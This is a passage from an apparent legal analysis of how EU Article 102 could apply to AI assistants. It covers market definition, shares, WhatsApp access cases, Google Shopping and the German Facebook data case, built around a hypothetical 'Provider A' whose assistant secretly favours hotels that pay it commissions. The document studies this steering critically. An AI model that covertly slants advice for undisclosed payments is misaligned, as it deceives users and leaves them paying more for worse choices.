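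A bigger problem is that most users may not notice the change, as in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. If an authority measured how many users left after a secret degradation, it might find almost none, and every assistant would look like a separate market. But users who do not know about a degradation may stay even if they have good alternatives. Asking what they would do if they knew would be fairer to Provider A and would probably lead to a wider market definition.

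An authority can also define the market too widely. The European Commission warns that if a firm has already raised its price above the competitive level, a further increase may drive customers to poor substitutes, which then appear to belong to the same market. Lawyers call this the cellophane fallacy. The same problem arises when an assistant already slants its answers, so the authority should start the test from a version of the assistant without the commercial arrangement.

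Because so many of its inputs are uncertain, the 14.3% figure is best used as a check on other evidence. The authority could look at what users did during an outage, whether Provider A treats search engines as competitors in its internal documents, and whether people who started using an assistant made fewer searches.

### Market shares and the 50% presumption

In EU law, a market share of 50% or more, held over a sustained period, is by itself evidence of dominance unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Court of Justice set this threshold in Akzo (1991). A firm with a smaller share can also be dominant, as the Court found in United Brands (1978), where the share was between 40% and 45%. The European Commission considers dominance generally unlikely below 40%, though still possible where customers depend on the firm or its rivals lack capacity.

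Provider A's 60% share is above the level at which dominance is presumed. It is also three times its nearest rival's share, which the Commission would count as further evidence. But the result depends on how the market is defined. If the market also included search engines, and their competing use equalled a fifth of all assistant use, Provider A's share would fall to 50%. It would fall to 40% if that competing use were half as large as assistant use, and to 30% if the two were equal.

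For free services, the Commission accepts the number of users, the number of transactions or intensity of use in place of sales. Figures for real assistants from the data company Sensor Tower and the French inquiry show how much the choice of measure matters. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) breaks down Sensor Tower's figures by firm.

| Measure | Figures |
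|---|---|
| Share of users worldwide, end of May 2026 | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% |
| Monthly users worldwide | ChatGPT over 1.1 billion, Gemini 662 million, Claude 245 million |
| Time spent in assistant apps, first quarter of 2026 | ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together nearly 90% |
| Visitors in France, September 2025 | ChatGPT 21.6 million, the highest of any assistant |

Claude is third by users but not among the top three by time spent in apps, perhaps because people often use it on the web, which the time figure leaves out. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) gives only the combined figure for time, so it does not show whether ChatGPT has more than half. Company figures add to the uncertainty. Google's chief executive said in May 2026 that Gemini had passed 900 million monthly users, over a third more than Sensor Tower's estimate. If that is right and the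 other estimates hold, ChatGPT's share of users would be nearer 42%.

Shares of queries would be better evidence than shares of users in a case about recommendations, because someone who asks one assistant forty questions a week and another assistant one question counts as a user of both. Public figures on queries are scarce. Google has published the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) it processes, but tokens are a poor substitute because the number used per request varies widely. The Autorité de la concurrence cites research in which tasks that an AI agent carries out in several steps use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. An authority can demand the query logs, and should analyse consumers and businesses separately. The economics consultancy Fideres reports that OpenAI remains strong among consumers while Anthropic has overtaken it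 in business use through APIs.

ChatGPT's published market share falls between the Commission's 40% guideline and the 50% presumption, so an authority could not rely on share alone to prove dominance. The figures are worldwide, and ChatGPT's share in the EU could be quite different.

### Three firms with 84%

The French authority reported that in May 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world's AI agents sector, its term for a group of services that includes assistants. The figure is the sum of the three user shares in the table. It shows that the sector is concentrated, but not that any one firm is dominant. Three firms with 28% each would also have 84%, and none would come close to the presumption of dominance. A large joint share also doesn't show that the three act together.

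Two or more firms can hold a dominant position jointly, which lawyers call collective dominance. The authority would have to show that they act as a single entity on the market, either because of links such as agreements and shared directors, or because the market allows them to coordinate without an agreement. If it succeeded, a joint share above 50% would count as evidence of dominance. Anthropic gets computing power from Google, among others, but a supply contract does not make the two a single entity unless it leads them to adopt a common policy.

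The European Commission assesses coordination without an agreement using a test drawn largely from Airtours, a 2002 judgment about British package holidays. The firms must be able to reach a common understanding of what to do, and each must be able to see whether the others are keeping to it. Each must also have reason to fear the consequences of departing from it. Finally, outside competitors and customers must be unable to undermine the arrangement.

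The three firms would have trouble meeting even the first condition. If they were coordinating on how to make money from users, their advertising policies would probably be similar. But OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them, and as of July Google had not put them in Gemini. Secret commissions would also be hard for rivals to detect, although a rival could test an assistant with thousands of questions. The Commission also notes that AI and algorithms may make coordination easier to monitor. The recent swings in market share are another sign that the firms may be competing.

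The Commission acknowledges that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against this kind of coordination. If all three firms separately decided to slant their answers, users would be no better off than if the firms had coordinated, but there would be no collective dominance.

### Starting an assistant is easier than expanding one

A high market share matters less if rivals can enter and grow. The Autorité de la concurrence found that launching an assistant had become easier because a company no longer needs to train its own model. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200. Even Apple and Amazon use other companies' models in their assistants.

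Renting a model creates its own risks. The supplier is often a competitor, and it can raise prices or change the model. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most powerful models, and lifted the restriction a few weeks later. An assistant built on either model would have lost access to it even though Anthropic hadn't chosen to withdraw it.

Expansion is harder, mainly because a new assistant has to reach users. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android phones, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use. Microsoft builds Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta offers its assistant inside WhatsApp, which has three billion users. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products connected to each company's own assistant. Colville argues for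 action against these companies, but respondents to the French inquiry, including firms in the industry, also named access to users as decisive.

Heavy use also produces data that help a provider improve its answers. The European Commission lists such advantages among the possible barriers to entry and mentions AI specifically. But assistants lack the direct network effects that protect social media, because a person does not benefit directly when a friend uses ChatGPT, as they would when a friend joins WhatsApp. Assistants still have indirect network effects, because a large user base attracts software developers and advertisers, whose services may make the assistant more useful.

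OpenAI and Anthropic both became large without owning an operating system or a major messaging service. OpenAI had the advantage of being first, and Anthropic made Claude available inside other companies' products, including Slack and Microsoft 365. Their success shows that defaults can be overcome, but both needed vast computing power, since an assistant's costs grow with its use. An authority investigating Provider A would therefore ask whether a rival could reach several times as many users and afford to serve them. The answer would be stronger evidence about dominance than the fact that dozens of assistants exist.

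### Whether users can leave

Many users have more than one assistant, which lawyers call multi-homing. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots February 2026* (2026) estimates that about 20% of people who use AI apps use at least two, and that the number is growing. The other 80% or so use only one app, though Google and Anthropic would see the multi-homing as evidence of choice. The 20% estimate may be too low if people use a second assistant through a browser.

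Multi-homing, or using several assistants, protects users only if they would use either assistant for the same task. Apptopia suggests that people find some apps better for certain tasks. Someone who writes code with Claude and plans holidays with Provider A uses two assistants, but may never compare Provider A's hotel advice with anyone else's. The Autorité de la concurrence also distinguishes using several assistants from being able to replace one with another.

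Users who switch assistants give up stored history. This includes what the old assistant saved from past conversations and any project folders with standing instructions, both of which make its answers more useful. Since early March 2026, Anthropic has promoted a way to move some of this to Claude. The user pastes a prepared request for their stored information into the old assistant and copies the reply into Claude. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini in France that spring.

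These tools make switching easier, but the old assistant's provider could block them by instructing the assistant not to answer such requests. They are also designed for people who switch completely, so they do little for someone who wants two assistants to share a memory. How much these limits matter depends on the task. An assistant that doesn't know the user could find a hotel in Lisbon nearly as well as one that does, but a year of work on a book would be harder to move.

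Provider A could argue that it would not exploit users over hotels, because they would switch to another assistant for everything. EU law has a test for a similar argument about printers and ink. The European Commission accepts that a printer maker's market power over cartridges is under control only if buyers can make an informed choice of printer that accounts for lifetime costs, they are likely to do so, and enough of them would respond to exploitation by choosing other printers within a reasonable time. By analogy, Provider A's argument fails the first condition, because users cannot compare assistants on commissions they do not know about.

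Powerful customers can sometimes restrain even a large supplier by threatening to switch or to sponsor a new rival. Individual users of a free assistant lack that power. A large company that buys a thousand subscriptions might get a promise of neutral advice for its staff, but the Commission does not rule out dominance just because one group of customers is protected.

### Whether changing leaders rule out dominance

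The strongest evidence against dominance is how quickly the market changes. According to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, and Claude's share in the United States more than tripled. Fideres notes that the leading models overtake one another every few months. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research centre generally sceptical of antitrust intervention, questions whether AI markets will develop as earlier digital platforms did.

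EU courts take this objection seriously. In 2013 the General Court upheld the Commission's approval of Microsoft's purchase of Skype, reasoning that high shares in a young, fast-growing market may not last. But the courts have also accepted that stable high shares can show dominance even in such a market, and a firm can be dominant while facing some competition.

Users can react quickly. In March 2026, Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store while people were boycotting OpenAI over a $200 million Pentagon contract (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). However, App Store rankings reflect downloads, and many of the people who downloaded Claude may have kept ChatGPT. They were also reacting to public news rather than a hidden commission.

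A provider's market share can also fall without its existing users leaving. ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026 while its market share was shrinking. At least part of the decline could therefore come from new users choosing Gemini or Claude while existing users stayed with ChatGPT. An authority could check this by following the same users over time and counting how many move their hotel questions, or all their questions, to another assistant.

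Changes in which model ranks best matter less than they seem to, because many people do not follow the rankings. The evidence of lock-in is also limited, particularly for consumers. Much of what Fideres says about it concerns businesses that have built their operations around one model. The evidence from 2026 does not justify presuming that today's leader will still lead in three years.

The case against Provider A therefore depends heavily on the history of its 60% share. If it has held about 60% for three years while better models came and went, the presumption of dominance is strong. If it had 80% a year ago and is losing two points a month, the authority's case is much weaker, and the market may change before the case ends.

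### How the US case against Meta failed

In December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, then called Facebook, over its acquisitions of Instagram and WhatsApp. The FTC alleged that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning services people use to keep up with friends and family. A judge dismissed the complaint in June 2021 because the FTC had not backed up its claim about Meta's market power, and the agency filed a more detailed one that August.

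The trial began only in April 2025. By then, people were using Facebook and Instagram largely to watch videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok and YouTube. On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. He put TikTok and YouTube in the same market as Meta's apps, and held that, whatever power Meta had in the past, the FTC had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly. The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal.

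A case about assistants could go the same way. Search engines now generate answers, and according to Colville, since mid-2026 all the major AI companies have released personal agents that can act for their users. If an authority opened a case in 2026 about assistants that recommend hotels, by 2031 it might be arguing about agents that book whole holidays and compete with travel companies.

An EU authority would be better placed than the FTC in one respect. The FTC was seeking a court order under a law aimed at present or imminent violations, so Meta's current position was decisive. The European Commission defines the market as it stood at the time of the conduct, and it can fine a firm for an abuse that has ended. Provider A would not escape liability just because a rival overtook it during the investigation. It could still win by showing that search engines were already close substitutes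 while it was taking the commissions. The authority would also find it harder to justify an order about future conduct once Provider A had lost its market power.

### Dominance in a product that carries an assistant

An authority may find it easier to prove dominance in an older market. Google's Gemini has 27.7% of assistant users, well below the Commission's 40% guideline, but the Commission found Google dominant in general internet search in its 2017 Google Shopping decision. OpenAI has a larger share of assistant users but no dominant search engine or operating system.

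The older market helps most when the assistant is part of the dominant product. If Google slanted the generated answers on its search page, it would harm users of its search engine, and an authority could rely on Google's dominance in search. The authority would have a harder case against slanted answers in the separate Gemini app. EU courts have sometimes found an abuse in a market that the firm did not dominate, as in the 1996 Tetra Pak case about drinks cartons. But they required close links with a market the firm did dominate, and Tetra Pak concerned the exclusion of competitors.

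Messaging and operating systems mainly give their owners control over which assistants reach users. The Commission relied on this point in June 2026, when it ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rival assistants during its investigation. But an Android user can open ChatGPT instead of Gemini, so dominance in operating systems doesn't show that Gemini's users are unable to switch. If Provider A also owned a popular operating system, the authority would still need to prove that Provider A had power over assistant users, but it could use preinstallation to help explain why the provider's 60% share had lasted.

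## Choosing between an exclusion case and an exploitation case

An authority that has proved steering and dominance still has to decide which kind of abuse to allege. Suppose Provider A also owned a hotel booking site, and its assistant sent travellers there even when a rival site had the same room for €25 less. The travellers would overpay, and the rival would lose customers it deserved to win. The authority could build an exploitation case on the travellers' loss, an exclusion case on the rival's, or a single case on both. The choice affects what the authority has to prove and whether the case covers Provider A's actual conduct, which involves hotels it does not own.

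### What each theory requires

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, an exclusion case requires that the dominant firm departed from "competition on the merits", which roughly means winning customers by offering something better or cheaper. Its conduct must also be capable of shutting rivals out or holding them back. Because capability is enough, the authority can act before any rival has left the market. It also doesn't have to show that any traveller paid more, since the EU courts accept that a firm can harm consumers by undermining competition itself.

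In an exploitation case, the authority can ignore rivals, but it has much less case law on what makes a trading condition "unfair". It also has to look closely at what happened to Provider A's users. The travellers' €25, which is useful background in an exclusion case, would be nearly the whole case here.

### Google Shopping as a model for assistants

The obvious exclusion theory for a biased assistant is self-preferencing, in which a firm treats its own services better than rivals' on a platform it controls. The leading case is Google Shopping. Comparison sites, which show what different shops charge for the same product, relied on Google's search results for visitors. Google displayed its own comparison service at the top of the search page, with pictures, while its algorithms tended to push rival sites down the list. The Commission found this unlawful in 2017. The General Court upheld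 the decision in 2021, and the Court of Justice did so in September 2024.

The theory requires two markets. Google used its dominance in general search to strengthen its position in comparison shopping, which lawyers call leveraging. Firms commonly favour their own products, and the European Commission accepts that no general rule forbids this, even for dominant firms. It looks for signs that the favouring goes beyond ordinary competition.

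One sign is that rivals depend on the platform as an important source of business that they cannot effectively replace, even if it is not indispensable. The Commission also asks whether the difference in treatment is unjustified, for instance because users expect the platform to be neutral and the firm departs from neutrality without telling them. It gives weight to favouring that is likely to influence users whatever the product's merits, particularly if it relies on their behavioural biases.

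An assistant that promoted its owner's booking site could meet these criteria fairly easily. People who ask for the best hotel probably expect an honest answer, and a provider that describes its choice as "the best match for you" encourages that expectation. The Commission lists "the steering of consumer behaviour or choice" among the forms that self-preferencing can take. It would be harder to prove that rival booking sites depend on the assistant, because they get customers from many other places.

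### Why partners who pay are harder to reach

The Commission defines self-preferencing as a firm favouring its own products, and Provider A owns neither the partner hotels nor a booking site. On a straightforward reading, Google Shopping therefore does not cover the partner scheme, although a traveller loses just as much by overpaying at a partner hotel as at one that Provider A owns.

An authority might get around this by arguing that the partner scheme is itself a product. The product that Google favoured in its shopping results was its comparison service. Shops sold the cameras listed there and paid Google for clicks. By the same reasoning, Provider A could be running a hotel booking service that competes with established booking sites. The argument would be quite good if users could choose dates and pay inside the assistant. If the assistant only names a hotel and Provider A collects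 a commission later, the scheme looks more like a way of funding the assistant than a separate service in a separate market.

Hotels outside the scheme could also claim discrimination, because the assistant ranks them below equally good hotels that belong to it. One example of abuse in Article 102(c) is applying "dissimilar conditions to equivalent transactions" where this puts some trading partners at a competitive disadvantage. Provider A would answer that any hotel can join by paying the same commission. If that is true, the hotels' complaint is weak, but this doesn't affect the users' complaint.

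The authority could also look for harm to rival assistants, but secret commissions alone do little to exclude them. The commissions make Provider A's advice worse, which should help its rivals if users notice. Provider A could spend the commissions on a better model, but it could do the same with any other revenue. An exclusion case would be stronger if the contracts stopped partner hotels from giving live prices to other assistants. That would be exclusive dealing, for which the Commission has a separate test, and rivals could explain exactly what they had lost.

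### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

The most developed cases about AI assistants concern access to WhatsApp. The Italian Competition Authority opened the first of these in July 2025, after Meta preinstalled its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp that March (*A576*, 2025). The authority said that Meta might be "imposing" the assistant on users.

The Italian authority's theory against Meta was tying, meaning that a firm uses a product people already have to push a second one on them. The allegation sounds like exploitation because Article 102(a) also speaks of "imposing" unfair terms. But according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the authority was concerned that Meta could channel WhatsApp's users into the new market for assistants without having to win them on merit. It did not allege that Meta AI gave its users bad advice.

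On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms for businesses that message customers through WhatsApp. The new terms barred "providers and developers of artificial intelligence or machine learning technologies", including companies that offer general-purpose assistants. ChatGPT and smaller assistants already on WhatsApp, such as Luzia, would have to leave by 15 January 2026.

The Italian Competition Authority added the new terms to its investigation in November. On 24 December, it ordered Meta to suspend them while the case continued. It found that the ban appeared to be an abuse because it could limit production, market access or technical development in chatbot services, and so harm consumers. It also thought the ban might irreparably harm competition before the investigation ended.

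In Brazil, Luzia and another assistant company, Zapia, complained to the competition authority, CADE, which suspended the terms in January 2026. Meta went to court, and a federal court lifted the suspension on 22 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal District Court suspended Administrative Council for Economic Defense preventive measure*. CADE says the same court later reversed itself and found the suspension proportionate. CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the suspension on 4 March. Meta had argued that chatbots could overload WhatsApp's systems and that AI companies did not need WhatsApp to compete. The tribunal thought a total ban was disproportionate to any such problem.

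Meta then let the chatbots back in but charged for their messages. CADE treated this as a breach of its order and in April upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day. The commissioner who led the case compared the charge to a "constructive refusal to deal", in which a firm sets terms so costly that they have the same effect as refusing. Meta called the fee commercially reasonable. On 30 April, it told CADE that a federal court in São Paulo had suspended the daily fine and ordered the two sides to hold conciliation talks, according to MLex's *Meta says São Paulo court has suspended daily fine over WhatsApp, AI* (2026).

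### The Commission's interim order

The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025 and at first excluded Italy because of the Italian case. In March 2026, Meta replaced the ban with a fee here too. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, as announced in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order is provisional, so the Commission had to show only that Meta had infringed the rules "at first sight" and that waiting risked serious and irreparable harm to competition.

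The Commission found that WhatsApp had apparently been dominant in consumer messaging across the European Economic Area since at least January 2023. It did not have to find dominance in AI assistants, whereas an authority bringing the case against Provider A would. Meta's apparent abuse was refusing to let rivals use infrastructure that it had built for other companies and previously opened to those rivals. The Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban in practice.

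Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that a dominant firm refusing access for the first time generally commits an abuse only if competitors cannot do without that access. The threshold can be lower when the firm withdraws access it has already given. The Wolters Kluwer post reaches a similar view from a judgment about Android Auto, a platform Google built for other companies to offer their phone apps in cars. Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants, but the Commission may not have to prove this if the Android Auto reasoning applies.

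The case for urgency was that early losses could become permanent. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera (2026), warned that the market might have "tipped" towards one company by the time a normal investigation ended. She also pointed out that Meta only had to return to what it had been doing until January. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest.

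The Commission published the full decision in October 2026. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta called the order "regulatory overreach", as quoted in Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. It appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising Meta. The court had not ruled on the appeal by early December 2026. The Commission has issued only one other interim order under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. Under earlier rules, it issued one against the data company IMS Health in 2001. The EU court suspended that order within months because it doubted both the legal theory and the claim of irreparable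 harm, according to Steptoe. Meta will probably attack the same two points.

All three authorities allege that Meta excluded rival providers of AI assistants. They treat WhatsApp's users as people who would lose a choice of assistant, and none alleges that Meta exploited those users.

### Google and the publishers

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation that covers possible exploitation as well as exclusion. It is examining Google's use of web publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI. *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* describes two possible abuses. Google may be "imposing unfair terms and conditions on publishers and content creators", and it may be giving itself privileged access to their content, which would put developers of rival AI models at a disadvantage.

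The first allegation is exploitation, and the second is exclusion. On the first, Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight* explains that Google is accused of unfairly using publishers' work to generate AI Overviews and the answers in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, without paying publishers or giving them a way to refuse.

The alleged victims are therefore businesses that supply Google with content, not the people who read its answers, so the investigation is only a partial precedent for Provider A. It shows that the Commission is willing to apply the idea of unfair terms to an AI service for which no money changes hands. But publishers know that Google is using their work and can measure the traffic they lose. They also compete with AI Overviews for readers, so an authority that protects them from exploitation may also be protecting a competitor. Neither point applies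 to Provider A's users. The Commission has opened the investigation but has not found that Google broke the law.

### Why enforcers prefer exclusion

Meta's fee illustrates the preference for exclusion cases. The Commission and CADE could have brought an exploitation case over whether the fee was unfair to the AI companies that had to pay it, but they would then have needed a way to calculate a fair fee. Instead they treated the fee as equivalent to a ban, so they needed to show only that it kept rivals out.

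The tests for exclusion are generally better developed than those for exploitation. The Commission's Guidelines have separate sections on eight kinds of exclusionary conduct, from predatory pricing to self-preferencing, and draw on decades of judgments for each. An authority that brings an exploitation case has to develop more of the legal test itself, and it risks condemning terms that do no harm.

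Rivals also make unusually good witnesses. They know when they have lost access, have records of their customers, and can pay lawyers to file complaints. Luzia and Zapia brought the Brazilian case to CADE, and Ribera noted that half the complainants in the EU case were American AI companies. Provider A's users have no such records, and most would not know they had anything to complain about. Hotels outside the scheme might suspect it, but could not see the assistant's instructions.

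An exclusion case may also allow the Commission to act sooner. The Commission can impose interim measures only to prevent serious and irreparable harm to competition. It could meet that test if companies were about to lose an important route to customers in a young market. It would have more trouble if travellers were overpaying by €25 a night, because compensation could in principle repair much of that harm, and competition between assistants might not suffer. Provider A could therefore probably keep taking secret commissions until the Commission reached a final decision.

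### Guidance that leaves out exploitation

The draft Guidelines that the Commission published on 1 August 2024 mentioned exploitation only in passing. Covington & Burling pointed to one paragraph and one footnote. The Commission took comments until the end of October and held a workshop in February 2025.

In the final version of 3 September 2026, the European Commission says in the main text, instead of the footnote, that the same conduct can both exclude and exploit. It added no test for exploitation, so it has a full set of guidelines for exclusionary abuse but none for exploitative abuse.

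Some of this is less surprising given the guidelines' history. Akman, Fumagalli and Motta (2025) observed that Article 102 had never had guidelines, unlike the rules on mergers and on agreements between companies. The new ones took more than three years even though they covered only exclusion. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the draft relied much more on presumptions than the final version, and the Commission retreated from several of them after heavy criticism. Adding exploitation, where there is less agreement and less case law, might well have delayed the whole project.

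The Guidelines summarise judgments and past decisions, and there are few exploitation decisions to summarise. But the lack of guidance on exploitation discourages authorities from bringing the cases that would produce more judgments. This may affect national authorities most, because they can use the Guidelines as a reference in exclusion cases but would have to start almost from scratch in an exploitation case against Provider A.

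### Which theory fits Provider A

In the audit, the assistant recommended a partner hotel in 24% of answers with the commercial arrangement off and 36% with it on. If the remaining answers recommended hotels outside the scheme, those hotels' share fell from 76% to 64%, a loss of about 16% of their recommendations.

This substantial loss of recommendations would probably cause only a small loss of business. On the French traffic estimates, Provider A would supply at most 3% of a hotel's visitors now and perhaps 15% by 2030. If bookings follow recommendations, the average outside hotel would lose 16% of those visitors, or about 0.5% of its business now and about 2.4% in 2030. Some small hotels would lose more, but an authority would struggle to argue that the scheme was driving hotels out of the market.

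Booking sites would be better plaintiffs if the authority could show that the partner scheme was a rival booking service. But if they get a similar share of their traffic from Provider A, losing all of it would reduce their visitors by at most 3%. The assistant is not yet as important a source of business for them as Google's search page was for comparison sites.

If the arrangement leads users to book more expensive or less suitable rooms, it harms them regardless of how many people find hotels through assistants, and even if the hotel and booking markets remain perfectly competitive. The exploitation theory directly addresses that harm.

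On these facts, exploitation is the stronger theory. Its weakness is that the authority would have to persuade a court that a slanted recommendation is an unfair trading condition. An exclusion case would have a firmer legal test, but the authority would have to find a competitor that the scheme had seriously harmed, and the facts about Provider A do not include one.

Either of two changes would reverse this assessment. If Provider A bought a booking site and favoured it, and assistants had become a major source of customers for booking sites, the authority could follow Google Shopping closely. If the hotel contracts prevented partners from working with other assistants, the authority could bring an exclusive-dealing case. Exclusion would be enough to establish an abuse in either situation, but a case that left out the users' claim might not protect travellers. Provider A could respond by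 letting every booking site and hotel bid for recommendations on equal terms, which could satisfy its rivals while travellers still received recommendations sold to the highest bidder.

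## Loss of privacy as an abuse: the Facebook case and its successors

The nearest thing to a precedent for the case against Provider A concerns personal data. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, decided that Facebook had exploited its users by making them accept far-reaching data collection to use its free social network. Two German courts and the EU Court of Justice then considered the dispute and disagreed about why such terms might be an abuse. Some of their theories fit AI assistants much better than others.

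### Data protection law as the yardstick

Facebook recorded what people did on its social network. It also collected data about them from its other services, such as Instagram and WhatsApp, and from other companies' websites and apps that used its tools, including the "Like" button. It linked all this data to their Facebook accounts. The Bundeskartellamt objected only to the data from outside the social network, known in the case as "off-Facebook data". Users had to agree to Facebook collecting this data to get an account.

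Facebook's dominance was much clearer than any assistant's is today. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook, Exploitative business terms pursuant to Section 19(1) GWB* (2019), more than 95% of daily social network users in Germany used Facebook, and competitors such as StudiVZ and Google+ had left the market or were leaving it. People could not easily move to another network unless their friends moved too.

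The authority used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as its standard for deciding whether the terms were unfair. It justified this with two earlier judgments of Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In VBL-Gegenwert, a case about a public-sector pension fund, the court had held that a dominant firm can abuse its position by using contract terms that break the civil-law rules on standard terms, particularly if the terms reflect its market power. In Pechstein, a speed skater's challenge to an arbitration clause, it had held that constitutional rights must count when one side can practically dictate the contract. The Bundeskartellamt reasoned that data protection law similarly protects individuals against more powerful organisations.

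Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data. Facebook said that it needed the data to provide its service and had a legitimate interest in them. The Bundeskartellamt replied that Facebook could run a personalised, advertising-funded network largely on the data people generated while using it. If a company could make data "necessary" just by building its product around them, it could entitle itself to unlimited data. The authority also did not accept that users had validly consented, because they had to agree or go without Facebook. It concluded that Facebook had breached the GDPR, that the breach was a manifestation of its market power, and that the terms were therefore abusive.

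This approach gives an authority a detailed written standard in place of the single word "unfair". But the GDPR applies to companies of every size, so the authority also had to explain why a breach was a matter for competition law.

### The Düsseldorf court's objections

Facebook appealed, and in August 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf suspended the decision until it could hear the full case. Polley, Baudenbacher and colleagues (2020) explain in *German Federal Court of Justice Provisionally Finds Facebook's Data Collection Practices Abusive* that the court thought the authority had not shown that Facebook took too much data, because it had not established what terms a competitive market would have offered. The court also held that a dominant firm does not commit an abuse merely by using unlawful terms. The authority would have had to prove that Facebook's market power enabled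 it to use them.

The judges added that users had lost no money, had agreed freely, and could do without a social network. The ruling was so emphatic that the European Audiovisual Observatory, in a note, called it "not difficult to guess" how the full case would end.

The point about free will is the least persuasive. The islanders in the ferry example can also stay at home, but doubling the fare would still exploit them. The point about the missing comparison is more serious, because calling terms excessive implies that other terms would have been normal. An authority investigating an assistant would face the same demand for a comparison, in a younger market with fewer examples of normal terms.

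### An "imposed extension of services"

The Federal Court of Justice overruled the Düsseldorf court on 23 June 2020 (KVR 69/19). It had no serious doubt that Facebook was dominant and had abused its dominance, but it relied on a different theory from the authority's. It called Facebook's conduct an *aufgedrängte Leistungserweiterung*, or "imposed extension of services".

The court distinguished two versions of Facebook. One is a social network that uses only the data people generate on it, which the court thought were enough to fund it. The other also uses data from outside Facebook, which makes it more personalised but requires users to give up more data. Some people want the first version, but Facebook offered only the second. This is like a ferry company selling tickets only with a three-course dinner. Passengers who just want to cross have to pay for the meal, and their complaint stands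 even if others enjoy it.

Noerr's *German Federal Court of Justice sets Facebook limits on data use* (2020) explains how the court dealt with the absence of a price. Users let Facebook process their data in exchange for the service, and Facebook uses the data to sell advertising. The court drew on the Bundeskartellamt's survey, in which many users said they would like more control over their data without having to give up Facebook, and many would have preferred to pay money. The court reasoned that in a competitive market, some company would have catered for these users.

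It also found harm to competitors. The extra data made Facebook's advertising more valuable, which made it harder for a new network to win the advertisers it would need to pay its costs. The data therefore helped protect Facebook from competition that was already weak.

The full reasons for this ruling show that the court considered privacy when it weighed the two sides' interests. It gave weight to the German constitutional right to "informational self-determination", meaning people's right to decide what happens to their data, and found that the GDPR did not justify Facebook's conduct. However, the case no longer rested on a breach of the GDPR but on users' lack of choice. Early commentary reported that data protection law played no part. *Supreme Court rules in cartel authority's favour in Facebook dispute* (Henrich, 2020) called compliance with the GDPR irrelevant to the outcome, and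 Polley and colleagues took the same view, but both accounts relied on a press release issued before the full reasons appeared.

Polley and colleagues doubted that this theory came from any established doctrine of abuse, and asked how anyone could determine what data collection would look like under competition. The survey is only a partial answer, because it showed that people wanted a less intrusive Facebook but not that a company could profitably supply one. The ruling was also provisional. The court had to decide only whether the authority's decision looked sound enough to enforce until the main case was decided, and its view did not bind the Düsseldorf judges hearing that case.

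### Whether dominance has to cause the abuse

Both courts and the authority looked for a link between Facebook's dominance and its terms, but they disagreed about what kind of link was enough. Which kind is required could decide a case about AI assistants.

The Düsseldorf court used the strictest test, asking whether Facebook could still have imposed the terms if it had not been dominant. Many companies without market power had similar terms, and people accepted those too. This suggested that people accepted Facebook's terms for some reason other than its dominance, such as the habit of clicking "accept" without reading.

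The Bundeskartellamt thought this was too strict. In its view, it did not matter whether a small company could have behaved the same way, as long as the conduct was linked to the firm's dominance through the law or through its effects. The legal link, which it called "normative causality", exists because data protection law takes a company's power into account, so ticking the same box might count as free consent on a small network but not on Facebook. The link through effects exists when the conduct does more damage because the firm is dominant, for instance by giving it data that rivals cannot match.

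The effects test is familiar from exclusion cases, where the same contract can affect the market differently depending on the firm's size. Any brewer can sign an exclusive contract with a pub, but if the brewer already supplies most pubs, its competitors may run out of places to sell their beer.

This reasoning is hard to apply to exploitation. The harm from exclusive contracts grows with the brewer's share because the harm is a loss of competition. A person whose browsing history is collected by a company loses the same privacy whether the company has 5% of the market or 95%. The effects test can therefore explain why Facebook's data collection hurt its rivals, but not why the users' own loss was an abuse of dominance.

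The Federal Court of Justice filled this gap by asking whether effective competition would have given users a better choice, rather than whether a weaker firm could have obtained the same consent. This made the practices of other companies a much weaker defence, because companies may copy a dominant firm's terms. To establish harm to rivals, it was enough that the conduct protected Facebook's position.

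The court did not treat the two harms as entirely separate. It accepted a looser causal link partly because the same conduct both exploited users and impeded competitors. This leaves some doubt about whether the looser link is enough when conduct exploits users without impeding competitors. Polley and colleagues thought the ruling suggested that exploitation requires strict causation but did not settle the question.

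To see the difference, suppose Provider A also runs an email service and requires users of its assistant to let it combine their conversations with their emails. The rival with 10% of users also has an email service and imposes the same condition.

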